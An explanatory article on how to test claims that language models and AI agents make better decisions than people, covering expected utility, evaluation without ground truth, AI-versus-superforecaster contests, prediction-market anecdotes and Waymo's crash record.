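# Can language models and AI agents make better decisions than people, and how could anyone check?

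## What a superhuman decision is and what it could be checked against

Companies are handing a growing share of their everyday decisions to language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in words. The best-known families are GPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model can answer a single question, or it can work as an agent, taking a series of steps with tools such as search, code or a company's own software, with little or no human input between steps. One or more models working this way make up an agentic workflow. Sellers and users often claim that these systems make better decisions than people. The claim is hard to test because there is no record of the right choice for most real decisions.

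OpenAI now offers products that let companies delegate some decisions to models. On 22 October 2026 it made its Decisions API generally available, which lets a company's software ask a model up to 400 questions in a single request, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The developer writes each question and its allowed answers, and the model returns a probability that some condition holds, one option from a fixed list, or a grade on a scale. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) lists classifying an input, routing a request and picking the next action as typical uses. Eight days later the company added optional automatic review to its Agents API, a service for agents that may run for days. In automatic review, a model approves or denies an agent's requests for tools and permissions based on the intent of the conversation and the risk.

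Early customers praise the speed of OpenAI's Decisions API. The news item *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes Box, a document company, which tested the service on 30 cases. It chose routes for certificates of insurance about five times faster than through OpenAI's general interface, with the same accuracy. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses the service to score the risk of commands that an agent is about to run, and reports accuracy comparable to that of leading models. Both companies compare one model with another, and none of the customers quoted reports how the model did against a person.

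Larger decisions are on the way too. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the bank JPMorgan Chase plans to use AI to decide how to vote as a shareholder.

### Prediction, decision and outcome

A prediction is a judgement of what is true or what will happen, often with a probability attached. A decision is a choice among available actions, made before anyone knows how things will turn out. An outcome is what happens after the action. People often confuse the three, and products like the Decisions API make this easy because they return a probability and the customer's software acts on it.

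*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the first two. It tested 40 "decision models", systems that take a description of a situation, a question and a list of options and give each option a probability. Many of the test cases come in pairs that differ in one decisive detail. In one pair, the price of an item plus shipping has to stay under 500.84 Swedish kronor. A shipping fee of 24.03 brings the total to 500.83, so the right answer is yes, while a fee of 24.05 brings it to 500.85, so the right answer is no. One model, Perplexity Decider, gave yes a probability of 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. It ranked the two cases correctly, but software that acts on the more probable answer would still accept both offers. Over 2,400 such yes-or-no pairs, the model ranked the two cases correctly 92.3% of the time but answered both correctly only 74.1%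 of the time.

Between a decision and its outcome stands luck. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, deals with luck by scoring an action on everything that might follow from it. List the possible states of the world, give each state s a probability p(s), and give each pair of action and state a utility u(a, s), a number for how good the result would be. The expected utility of action a is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

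EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

The best decision is the action with the highest expected utility. When the probabilities are the decision-maker's own, the theory is called subjective expected utility. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, calls it the most widely shared normative benchmark in decision theory but does not argue that it is the only correct account of rational choice.

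Take a fruit grower who has to decide by evening whether to run heaters against frost. Heating costs $10,000 and saves the crop for certain. A frost without heating costs $100,000. The forecast gives a 30% chance of frost. In thousands of dollars:

EU(heat) = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × (−10) = −10

EU(wait) = 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 0 = −30

Heating is by far the better decision. But on seven nights in ten there is no frost, and the grower who heated ends up $10,000 worse off than the neighbour who didn't. Judging the two growers by a single night's result would therefore usually favour the one who made the worse decision.

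The ranking also depends on what the grower could know. Below a 10% risk of frost, waiting becomes the better choice, so the same action is sound under one forecast and wasteful under another. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do science, separates what the agent chose from whether the available evidence justified the choice. Assessing this can be difficult when the choice is part of a long stretch of generated reasoning, because the evaluator has to work out what the alternatives were and what criteria the agent used.

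Agents can also mistake luck for quality. Many of them write short lessons into memory after a task and read them before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested whether a chance failure gets into such a lesson and changes the next decision. The experiment covered 11 language-model services, and its analysis was registered in advance. Two instructions for writing the lesson lowered how often models picked the worse tool after a chance failure. The rate fell to 7.5% with an instruction that added three sentences about decision quality, and to 3.1% with one that offered "no change" as an option. Luck still had an effect under both. The experiment did not estimate how often working agents meet such situations.

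### Superhuman compared with whom

A decision policy is a rule, or a person or system acting as one, that maps what the decider knows about a case to an action. To claim that a machine decides better than people is to claim something about the difference between two policies. Write Y for the measure of how well a case turns out and E for the average over a set of cases. The claim is then that this difference is above zero:

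Δ = E[Y under the AI policy] − E[Y under the human policy]

Superhuman here means better than a specified group of people, on a specified measure, over a specified set of cases. Unless all three are specified, the claim is too vague to test.

The orchard shows how far the verdict can move. Suppose that half the nights in a season carry a 30% risk of frost and the other half a 1% risk, and that an AI system heats on the risky nights only. It loses 10 on each risky night and an average of 1 on each quiet one, which comes to 5.5 per night over the season. Here it is against three sets of people, in thousands of dollars per night:

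| Human comparison | Policy | Average result | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grower | Heats every night | −10 | +4.5 |
| Best expert | Reads the same forecast, heats on risky nights | −5.5 | 0 |
| Team with its usual tools | Has sensors that settle by evening whether frost will come, heats only then | −1.55 | −3.95 |

The system beats the average grower, ties with the best one and loses to a team with good instruments. A seller could truthfully advertise the first result and leave out the other two.

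Changing the measure can reverse even that row's result. The AI's worst night costs 100, because frost occasionally comes on a night with a 1% risk, while the average grower heats every night and never loses more than 10. A farm that would go bankrupt after one lost crop has good reason to stay with the average grower. The choice of nights also matters. A test on risky nights alone would show no difference between the two, while a test on quiet nights alone would put the AI ahead by 9.

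The same thing happens on real tests. Zhuang and colleagues found two models of similar size only 2.6 points apart on a collection of 35 public test sets. On their own grouped cases, where a model earns credit only by getting every case in a group right, the same two models scored 70.1% and 44.2%. The comparison also has to define "the AI policy" as a particular model at a particular setting. On a subset of 1,296 cases, GLM-5.3 got 93.5% of the groups right at a higher reasoning setting and 81.5% at its lowest.

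Sometimes people disagree about what Y should be. Fish and colleagues point out that when a manager assigning tasks to workers has to trade efficiency against equality, several answers could count as correct. They find the same problem in earlier research on how language models play games, where some studies score a model as good when it plays "rationally" and others when it cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, so the two standards call for opposite moves. Fish and colleagues therefore describe such choices instead of grading them. They use one score for where a model strikes the balance, and others for how consistently it does so and how well it handles a version of the task with a single clear goal. A decision that involves such a tradeoff can't be called superhuman until somebody picks the goal.

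### The outcome nobody sees

The orchard decision is unusually easy to evaluate. Frost comes or stays away whatever the grower does, so by morning the evaluator can use the temperature to work out what either choice would have cost. Most decisions can't be checked this way. If a doctor prescribes a drug and the patient recovers, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered without it. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome with the drug and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The effect of the decision on this patient is Y(1) − Y(0), but one of those terms, the counterfactual outcome, is always missing. Better record-keeping cannot supply it, because the same patient cannot both take the drug and go without it.

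This is why nobody can check a single decision by its outcome. A good result may have come about anyway, and after a bad one, the alternative may have been worse. Even if we knew the outcomes of both the choice and its alternative, luck would still be a problem, as it is for the grower.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare average outcomes. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin for each patient and lets the AI policy decide for heads and the doctors decide for tails. Because the coin toss is unrelated to patients' health, the two groups contain the same mix of patients, apart from chance differences. The average outcome in the first group estimates E[Y under the AI policy], the average in the second estimates E[Y under the human policy], and the difference between them estimates Δ. The hospital learns which policy does better on average, but not which individual decisions were right.

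Comparing average results requires enough cases. On nights with a 30% risk of frost, the results of waiting have a standard deviation of about 46. Over 21 such nights, the standard error (the typical error in the measured average) is about 10, half the true gap of 20 between waiting and heating. If the true gap were 1 and the standard deviation the same, it would take about 8,400 nights to bring the standard error down to half the gap. Small advantages over people therefore take many cases to establish, and a claim based on a few dozen cases can be trusted only if the advantage is large.

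Often the AI advises and a person decides. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial for this situation that randomises, case by case, whether the person receives the AI's recommendation. Researchers can use the data to compare people alone, people with AI advice and the AI alone. Assessing the AI alone relies most on statistical inference, because the AI never makes the final decision in such a trial. When a trial is not possible, evaluators use past records, which often contain outcomes only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

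Agents complicate the averaging. An agent chooses its next step in the light of the last one, and its owner may shut it down the moment things go badly, so its decisions do not form a fixed number of independent cases. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, work out what an evaluator can still conclude. One of their examples is a coding agent that changes a live product, where a change counts as correct if it raises average user engagement by at least 10% without causing more crashes. Nobody observes that average over all users. There are only experiments on some of them, with noise. Let θᵢ be 1 if decision i was correct and 0 if it was not. The quality of the agent is a weighted sum

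θ* = Σᵢ cᵢθᵢ

and if each of M decisions gets the weight 1/M, this is simply the share of decisions that were correct.

Because no θᵢ can be observed, the method uses e-values as evidence about it. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, so a true hypothesis would produce a value of 20 or more at most one time in twenty. For each decision, the method collects e-values against the hypothesis that the change was correct and others against the hypothesis that it was not. It uses them to compute upper and lower bounds on the agent's quality, which stay valid on average even if the owner stopped the agent because of what the data showed. Cho and colleagues tested the method on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, whose task was to make an open-source Python package run faster.

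A valid bound can be too loose to be useful. "At most all of the decisions were correct" is always true, as the paper acknowledges, and how much an evaluator can tighten that bound depends on how informative the experiments were. The result is a range for the share of good decisions, and it doesn't certify any particular decision.

### Five standards

An evaluator scores a decision against an independent standard, usually called ground truth. Outcomes are one of five standards in common use.

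| Standard | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes | Which policy does better on average, given enough comparable cases | Whether a particular decision was right |
| Computed optimum | How far each choice falls short of the best one | Whether the artificial task resembles the real one |
| Expert answer key | How often the machine agrees with those experts | That the machine is better than the experts |
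| Consistency among choices | Whether the choices fit together under a stated theory | Whether the beliefs behind them are true or the goals worth having |
| Human approval | Whether people accept the decision | Whether it led to a better result than their own choice would have |

A computed optimum is the clearest of these, but it requires an artificial setting. Fish and colleagues built simulated businesses in which an agent buys equipment, assigns workers to tasks or sets prices over 100 rounds. The agent has to learn by trial how good the equipment is, whom the workers prefer or what customers will pay. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they can calculate the best possible action in every round and how far the agent fell short of it. They contrast this with VendingBench, a simulated vending-machine business that also scores by profit but has no known maximum, so its scores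 don't show how much room for improvement remains. In their tests, more recent models generally scored higher. Zhuang and colleagues similarly use a program to generate each case and calculate the answer, then check it with a second program written by someone who had not read the first. The two programs agreed on all 7,800 cases. These results don't show whether a company's own suppliers and customers behave like the simulated ones.

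Most business decisions come with no such calculation, so evaluators usually use an answer key instead. Helzner raises two objections to keys. The first concerns a key of correct choices, which records the choice an informed judge would make on each problem. Asking experts about every problem is expensive, and experts disagree, so the key depends on who was asked. Helzner ran into this when studying language models that triage insurance claims. No key existed, and he concluded that he could not credibly produce one under realistic conditions.

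Helzner's second objection is to keys that record outcomes. He argues that they measure the wrong thing, because an outcome depends on how the uncertainty resolved, which the decision-maker could not control. They also leave out what the decision-maker believed and wanted at the time, so a choice that made good sense on the information available can score poorly against a key based on different information. Helzner allows that outcomes can stand in for decision quality under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities, but he was not willing to assume either in the insurance study.

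The two objections are not equally strong. Luck averages out over many randomised cases, so the second objection's point about luck applies to scoring decisions one at a time and much less to comparing two policies over thousands of cases. Averaging does not remove the effect of unequal information. A machine with better data will get better outcomes than a person who reasons equally well without it. This hardly matters to a company that only wants results, but a researcher who wants to know which reasons better has to give both the same information first.

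The first objection, about experts, means that an answer key made of experts' choices can't show that a machine's decisions are superhuman. A machine that decides better than the experts loses a mark each time it departs from their choices, and the best it can do is match them perfectly. The key can show at most that a machine has reached the level of the experts who wrote it, or that it agrees with them more often than other people do.

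Answer keys can also have simpler faults. Zhuang and colleagues found that on one public test set with two possible answers, a rule that ignored the content of the questions got 73.0% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a second language model as the judge saves the cost of experts, but Cho and colleagues warn that even a fairly accurate judge can produce badly biased labels and make the stated margins of error invalid.

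Helzner proposes dropping the answer key and measuring how closely a model's choices follow expected-utility reasoning. This requires neither experts nor outcomes, but it tests only consistency. Helzner acknowledges that a decision-maker with unusual beliefs and values can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with the key.

Human approval is the easiest standard to apply, because people who sign off on a machine's decisions already leave a record of doing so. That record measures whether they accepted the decisions, and a person who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one that looks good will approve both. In OpenAI's automatic review, a model gives the approval, so an approved request shows that one model accepted what another was about to do.

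## Forecasting contests between AI systems and expert forecasters

Forecasts are the easiest to check of the judgements that people now hand to machines. A question such as whether OpenAI will file to go public before 15 March 2026 has a closing date and an answer that anyone can look up, and the forecaster commits to a probability before the answer exists. A person and a machine can both be scored on the same question, because the answer rarely depends on who made the forecast. A doctor's decision to treat a patient is harder to check, because the record doesn't show what would have happened without the treatment.

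In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock was puzzled that eminent analysts disagreed so deeply about the cold war, so he began collecting predictions that could be checked against later events. According to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group of people with real skill, whom he called superforecasters. They are now the usual human benchmark for AI forecasting systems.

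Testing language models on past events requires extra care, because a model may have read the answer during training, or its search tool may return an article written after the supposed forecast date. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, calls this problem foreknowledge bias. The team needed a separate process to detect it. A prospective test avoids the problem by recording forecasts before anyone can know the outcome. The two main contests between machines and experts, ForecastBench and FutureEval, are prospective.

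### Scoring a probability

The most common score for a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25, and one who is always certain and right gets 0.

Here are two invented forecasters on five questions:

| What happened | Bold forecaster | Score | Cautious forecaster | Score |
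|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | **0.167** | | **0.134** |

The bold forecaster did better on four of the five questions but lost overall because of a confident wrong answer on the fourth. Without that question, the bold forecaster would have won, 0.006 to 0.078, so five questions are far too few to rank forecasters.

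The squaring has a purpose. If an event has a true probability q, the expected score of a forecaster who states p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honestly. The term also measures the penalty for poor calibration, the mismatch between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, and give the example of a model that gives 0.6 when the true probability is 0.85. An error of that size worsens the expected score by 0.0625 per question. Their system applies a statistical correction that moves its probabilities away from 50%.

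The second term comes from chance, and skill can't reduce it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.02 for an event with a 2% chance. A mediocre forecaster with easy questions can therefore get a better Brier score than an excellent one with hard questions. A fair contest has to give everyone the same questions or adjust for difficulty.

### The superforecasters of July 2024

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a contest that keeps adding new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs it. Each round now has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, where people forecast events or bet on them.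 On a prediction market, a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and trades at 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%.

In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed every model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters, as it reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of these systems came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters the results and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked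 above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the case for parity is weaker there, although these entries were also called statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A test with few questions will fail to distinguish most forecasters from one another. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

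ForecastBench publishes an index that rescales the Brier score so that higher is better. The formula is (1 − √Brier) × 100, so constant answers of 50% score 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In October 2026, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. The last figure is the relevant one for a company that sends its questions to an off-the-shelf model. Even 68.9 is a modest score, since a forecaster would get it by giving a 68.9% probability to each of a list of events that all then happened.

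The sharpest reply, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems have since kept improving and have faced different questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but anyone can check this objection. The comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute concedes grows less reliable with time.

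Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally argue in teams and revise. It cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. The complaint is fair, though the benchmark compares machines with the superforecasters' median, which benefits somewhat from averaging but not from discussion. The machines therefore tied with a panel of experts who, two years earlier, had little chance to confer. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results appear to be out as of early December.

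### The price in the prompt

A more awkward objection is that ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, as it stood ten days before forecasts were due. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. A model could reach such a high correlation by taking the price and adjusting it slightly.

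In *The Copier Line* (August 2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price, question by question, over hundreds of thousands of settled forecasts. The analysis found that 442 of the entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The correction is needed because 527 tests will produce some false winners. An entry with no edge over the market has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than it. Before any correction, the market clearly beat 437 entries. If the other 90 were all as good as the market, luck alone would make about two of them look significantly better. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) were the only two that did.

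Dominus argues that these two should be read without the correction, since other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the designated comparison group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute named it in July for topping a leaderboard of hundreds, and much of the data behind that ranking is also in the August test. So the evidence that the superforecasters added something to the price is cleaner than the evidence that Cassi's system did, even though the system's measured edge is slightly larger (0.022 against 0.017 in Brier score).

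The test was also a little harder than its headline suggests. It scores everyone against the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate. Some entries may have improved on the old price and still failed to beat the new one. Dominus estimates that submitting the price in the prompt would score 70.9 on the market half of the index. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, while three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored 70.9 or lower.

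The institute runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without it they score 51.5, barely better than answering 50% to everything. With it they score 68.1, but they would have scored higher by copying the price unchanged. These models lack the research tools of the top entries, so the result is weak evidence about Cassi. It does suggest that a plain model may forecast poorly for private decisions, because no market quotes a price on whether a company's new warehouse will open on time.

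The better systems must be doing more than copying market forecasts. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's forecaster on 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, which were much harder than ForecastBench's questions. The forecaster did slightly worse than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price did better than the price alone. That could not happen if the system only repeated information already reflected in the price.

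Good Judgment also describes a test by the *Financial Times* on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning relied on market trackers. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. That meeting is weak evidence of greater skill, because when the cut came, a forecast of 92% scored only 0.0064 worse than a forecast of 100% on the Brier scale. The superforecasters would have received the worst possible score if the Fed had not cut rates.

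### Fresh opponents every season

FutureEval, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, avoids relying on outdated human forecasts. In each season with a human comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") competes against bots on new questions. The spring 2026 season, described in *FutureEval spring results*, had 99 shared questions on topics such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. This also addresses the complaint about experts working alone. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of the same window and could not see the Pros' answers.

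Metaculus picks the bot team by ranking all bots on questions that the Pros don't answer and taking the top ten. Choosing the ten best bots on the questions that both teams answer would have rewarded luck on those questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability), using the probability each team gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 80% to an event that occurred and the bots gave it 65.5%, the bots score −20 on that question. The last column below applies this to each season's average.

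| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of a Pro forecast of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73.2% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67.0% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) | 79.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer figure. The large change between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is unlikely to be luck, since the two intervals don't overlap. The further change from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be chance. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as a place where Pros led AI systems by a large margin, but the results of the two latest seasons no longer support that.

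These results don't establish a tie either. In spring the true gap could have been anything from a Pro lead of nearly 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. The Pros did better on 64% of that season's questions, according to Metaculus, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. As in the five-question table, one side can win more questions without having the higher average score.

Individual results still favour people. In Q2 2025 all ten Pros finished above every bot, according to Metaculus. In spring nine of the ten did. In summer, Wilson reports, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. The bot team still drew level with the Pro team that season because taking the median removes some of the errors that single bots make and others don't share. In spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, compared with −1.25 for the team of ten bots. Adding weaker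 bots undoes the gain, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The team that ties with the Pros combines ten systems from different makers, and most of these systems run several language models and searches of their own.

Whether an AI system appears to beat human forecasters can depend on which people it is compared with. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, a simple bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the bot also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. That put it below the middle of this smaller group.

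Whether machines will pull ahead is disputed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already near the limit. In terms of the Brier formula, they think experts have made the first term small, so most of the remaining error is the unavoidable q(1 − q). Level scores in two seasons are consistent with their view, but also with AI that is still improving and is just now passing the human level. Only further seasons can show which is right.

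### Fortunes on prediction markets

Some people think trading profits have already settled whether AI systems can forecast better than experts. The writer Scott Alexander believes what founders of forecasting companies told him at a conference, which he reported in July 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio built not to depend on whether the market rose or fell.

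These stories are a selective sample, because a founder whose bot lost its $35 has little reason to talk about it at a conference. Suppose 40 companies run such portfolios with no skill, and luck gives their yearly results a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around the market return. About one in twenty will beat the market by 25 points or more, so about two of the 40 founders can truthfully report doing so. A listener who hears only from those two learns almost nothing about whether the bots have skill.

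The Kalshi story is harder to dismiss. The money grew about 57,000-fold, and no system of fair bets gives a gambler more than a 1-in-57,000 chance of that. (The same reasoning makes a large e-value strong evidence.) But if 57,000 people each staked $35 on fair bets, one of them could end up with the whole $2 million without any skill. If the founder had announced one account in advance and published every trade, the result would be overwhelming evidence of an edge over the prices on Kalshi. As it is, nobody can say how surprising one winner is without knowing how many other accounts there were, including any that the same people opened and abandoned.

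A bot could have a real edge over Kalshi's prices without being more accurate than a superforecaster on any single question, because it can make a lot of money from careless bettors. Alexander attributes the edge to bots being fast and tireless. A skilled person may need hours to find a mispriced market and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while a bot can search hundreds of markets a week. The founder told him that the feat could not be repeated because his AI had already taken the easy money.

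Preseen, the company behind the Kalshi story, entered two bots in the spring FutureEval season. They came 11th and 15th in the individual ranking on the shared questions, behind nine Pros. Preseen finished third in the spring Metaculus Cup, behind two people, but partway through the summer Cup its bot Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. Alexander concludes, more cautiously than his title suggests, that the best people and the best bots are too close to separate, though the bots may be slightly ahead in finance and the people slightly ahead elsewhere.

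### From a forecast to a decision

Even if machines forecast as well as the best people, a manager can't act on a forecast alone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works in the industry with Preseen, writes that decision makers have trouble knowing what to do with the probability of one outcome on its own. They also need to know what would make that outcome more or less likely, and what else they could do.

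Take a manufacturer that depends on one supplier for a part. If the supplier fails, the manufacturer loses $1 million. It could wait and hope. It could spend $120,000 on lining up a second supplier, which would cut the loss to $200,000. Or it could pay its supplier in advance, at a cost of $60,000, which would make the supplier less likely to fail in the first place. In thousands of dollars:

| Option | Cost up front | Chance that the supplier fails | Loss if it fails | Expected total cost |
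|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 25% | 1,000 | 250 |
| Line up a second supplier | 120 | 25% | 200 | 170 |
| Pay in advance | 60 | 10% | 1,000 | 160 |

Paying in advance is the best choice by a small margin. If the chance of failure after an advance were 12% instead of 10%, the expected cost would be 180 and the second supplier would be the better choice. An error of two percentage points in the forecast for one action could therefore change the decision. The contests score forecasts of what will happen, so they would never score the forecast for an action the manufacturer did not take.

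The forecast also leaves out the manufacturer's goals. A firm that can't survive losing half a million should choose the second supplier, whose worst case costs 320, over the advance, whose worst case costs 1,060. Someone also has to think of the advance, because even a perfect forecaster who is asked only about waiting and a second supplier won't mention it.

Forecasts for each action are called conditional forecasts, and they can mislead. Suppose that three suppliers in ten are in financial trouble. Without an advance, 60% of the troubled suppliers and 10% of the healthy ones fail. An advance cuts these figures to 24% and 4%. Averaged over all suppliers, that gives the 25% and 10% in the table. But suppose that other firms mostly paid in advance when they had learned that a supplier was in trouble, so that in their records nine in ten of the suppliers who got an advance were troubled, against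 one in ten of the rest. In those records, 22% of suppliers with an advance failed, compared with 15% of those without. A forecaster who answers "If we see an advance, how likely is failure?" will correctly say 22%, and the manufacturer will conclude that advances do harm. The manufacturer needs a causal forecast of how likely failure is if it makes the payment whatever the supplier's condition.

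Alexander (2026) gives a political example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If the economy does badly after a party wins an election, the reason may be that the party won because the economy was already bad. He reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts as a feature.

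The manufacturer might avoid the trap by asking separately about troubled and healthy suppliers, with and without an advance, and then averaging the answers, weighted by the true share of each kind of supplier. That recovers the 25% and 10%. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for a machine. The method works only if the list includes the relevant factors, and Alexander knows of no study that measures how well it works.

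A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a trusted AI system publishes a high probability that the supplier will fail, other customers may leave and cause the failure. The forecast would then get an excellent Brier score for an event it helped cause. Alur and colleagues note the same problem in financial markets, where widely available AI forecasters would change the prices they predict. Contest questions mostly avoid this problem. The Federal Reserve, for example, is unlikely to set interest rates based on a bot's Metaculus forecast. The problem is more likely inside a company, where forecasts go directly to people who can cause or prevent the outcome.

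Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which a player can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. Repeating this many times shows the range of results under each choice, which records of real decisions can't show. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, so scores in the game won't match scores on real events. Alexander says the researchers hope that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions will be similar in both.

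## Driverless taxis and the count of crashes

Driverless taxis let researchers score a machine's actions, rather than its predictions as in forecasting contests. The machine is a driving system, not a chatbot. Its software uses the car's sensors to decide from moment to moment whether to brake, yield, turn or wait. Researchers judge these decisions in aggregate, by dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven and comparing the result with the rate for people driving in the same cities.

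Nearly all the evidence comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that American operators have to report their crashes to the federal government but not their miles, and that only Waymo publishes full figures for its driverless mileage. The other companies release very limited figures or none, so outsiders can't track how often their cars crash.

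### Waymo's record

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, compared the company's driverless cars with people driving in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same hours. Their paper, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, but its comparison doesn't match the hour of driving.

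| Crashes with | Reduction over 127 million miles (95% interval) | Reduction over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% (77 to 88) | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% (80 to 93) | 82% |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% (78 to 100) | 95% |

The last figure is based on about three crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

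Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type. In the next table, "expected" means the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. The intervals follow from the counts, assuming that crashes happen independently and that the human crash rate is exact.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94 to 98) |
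| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% (36 to 58) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84 to 97) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90 to 99.7) |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% (69 to 91) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74 to 94) |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% (37 to 73) |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% (63 to 92) |

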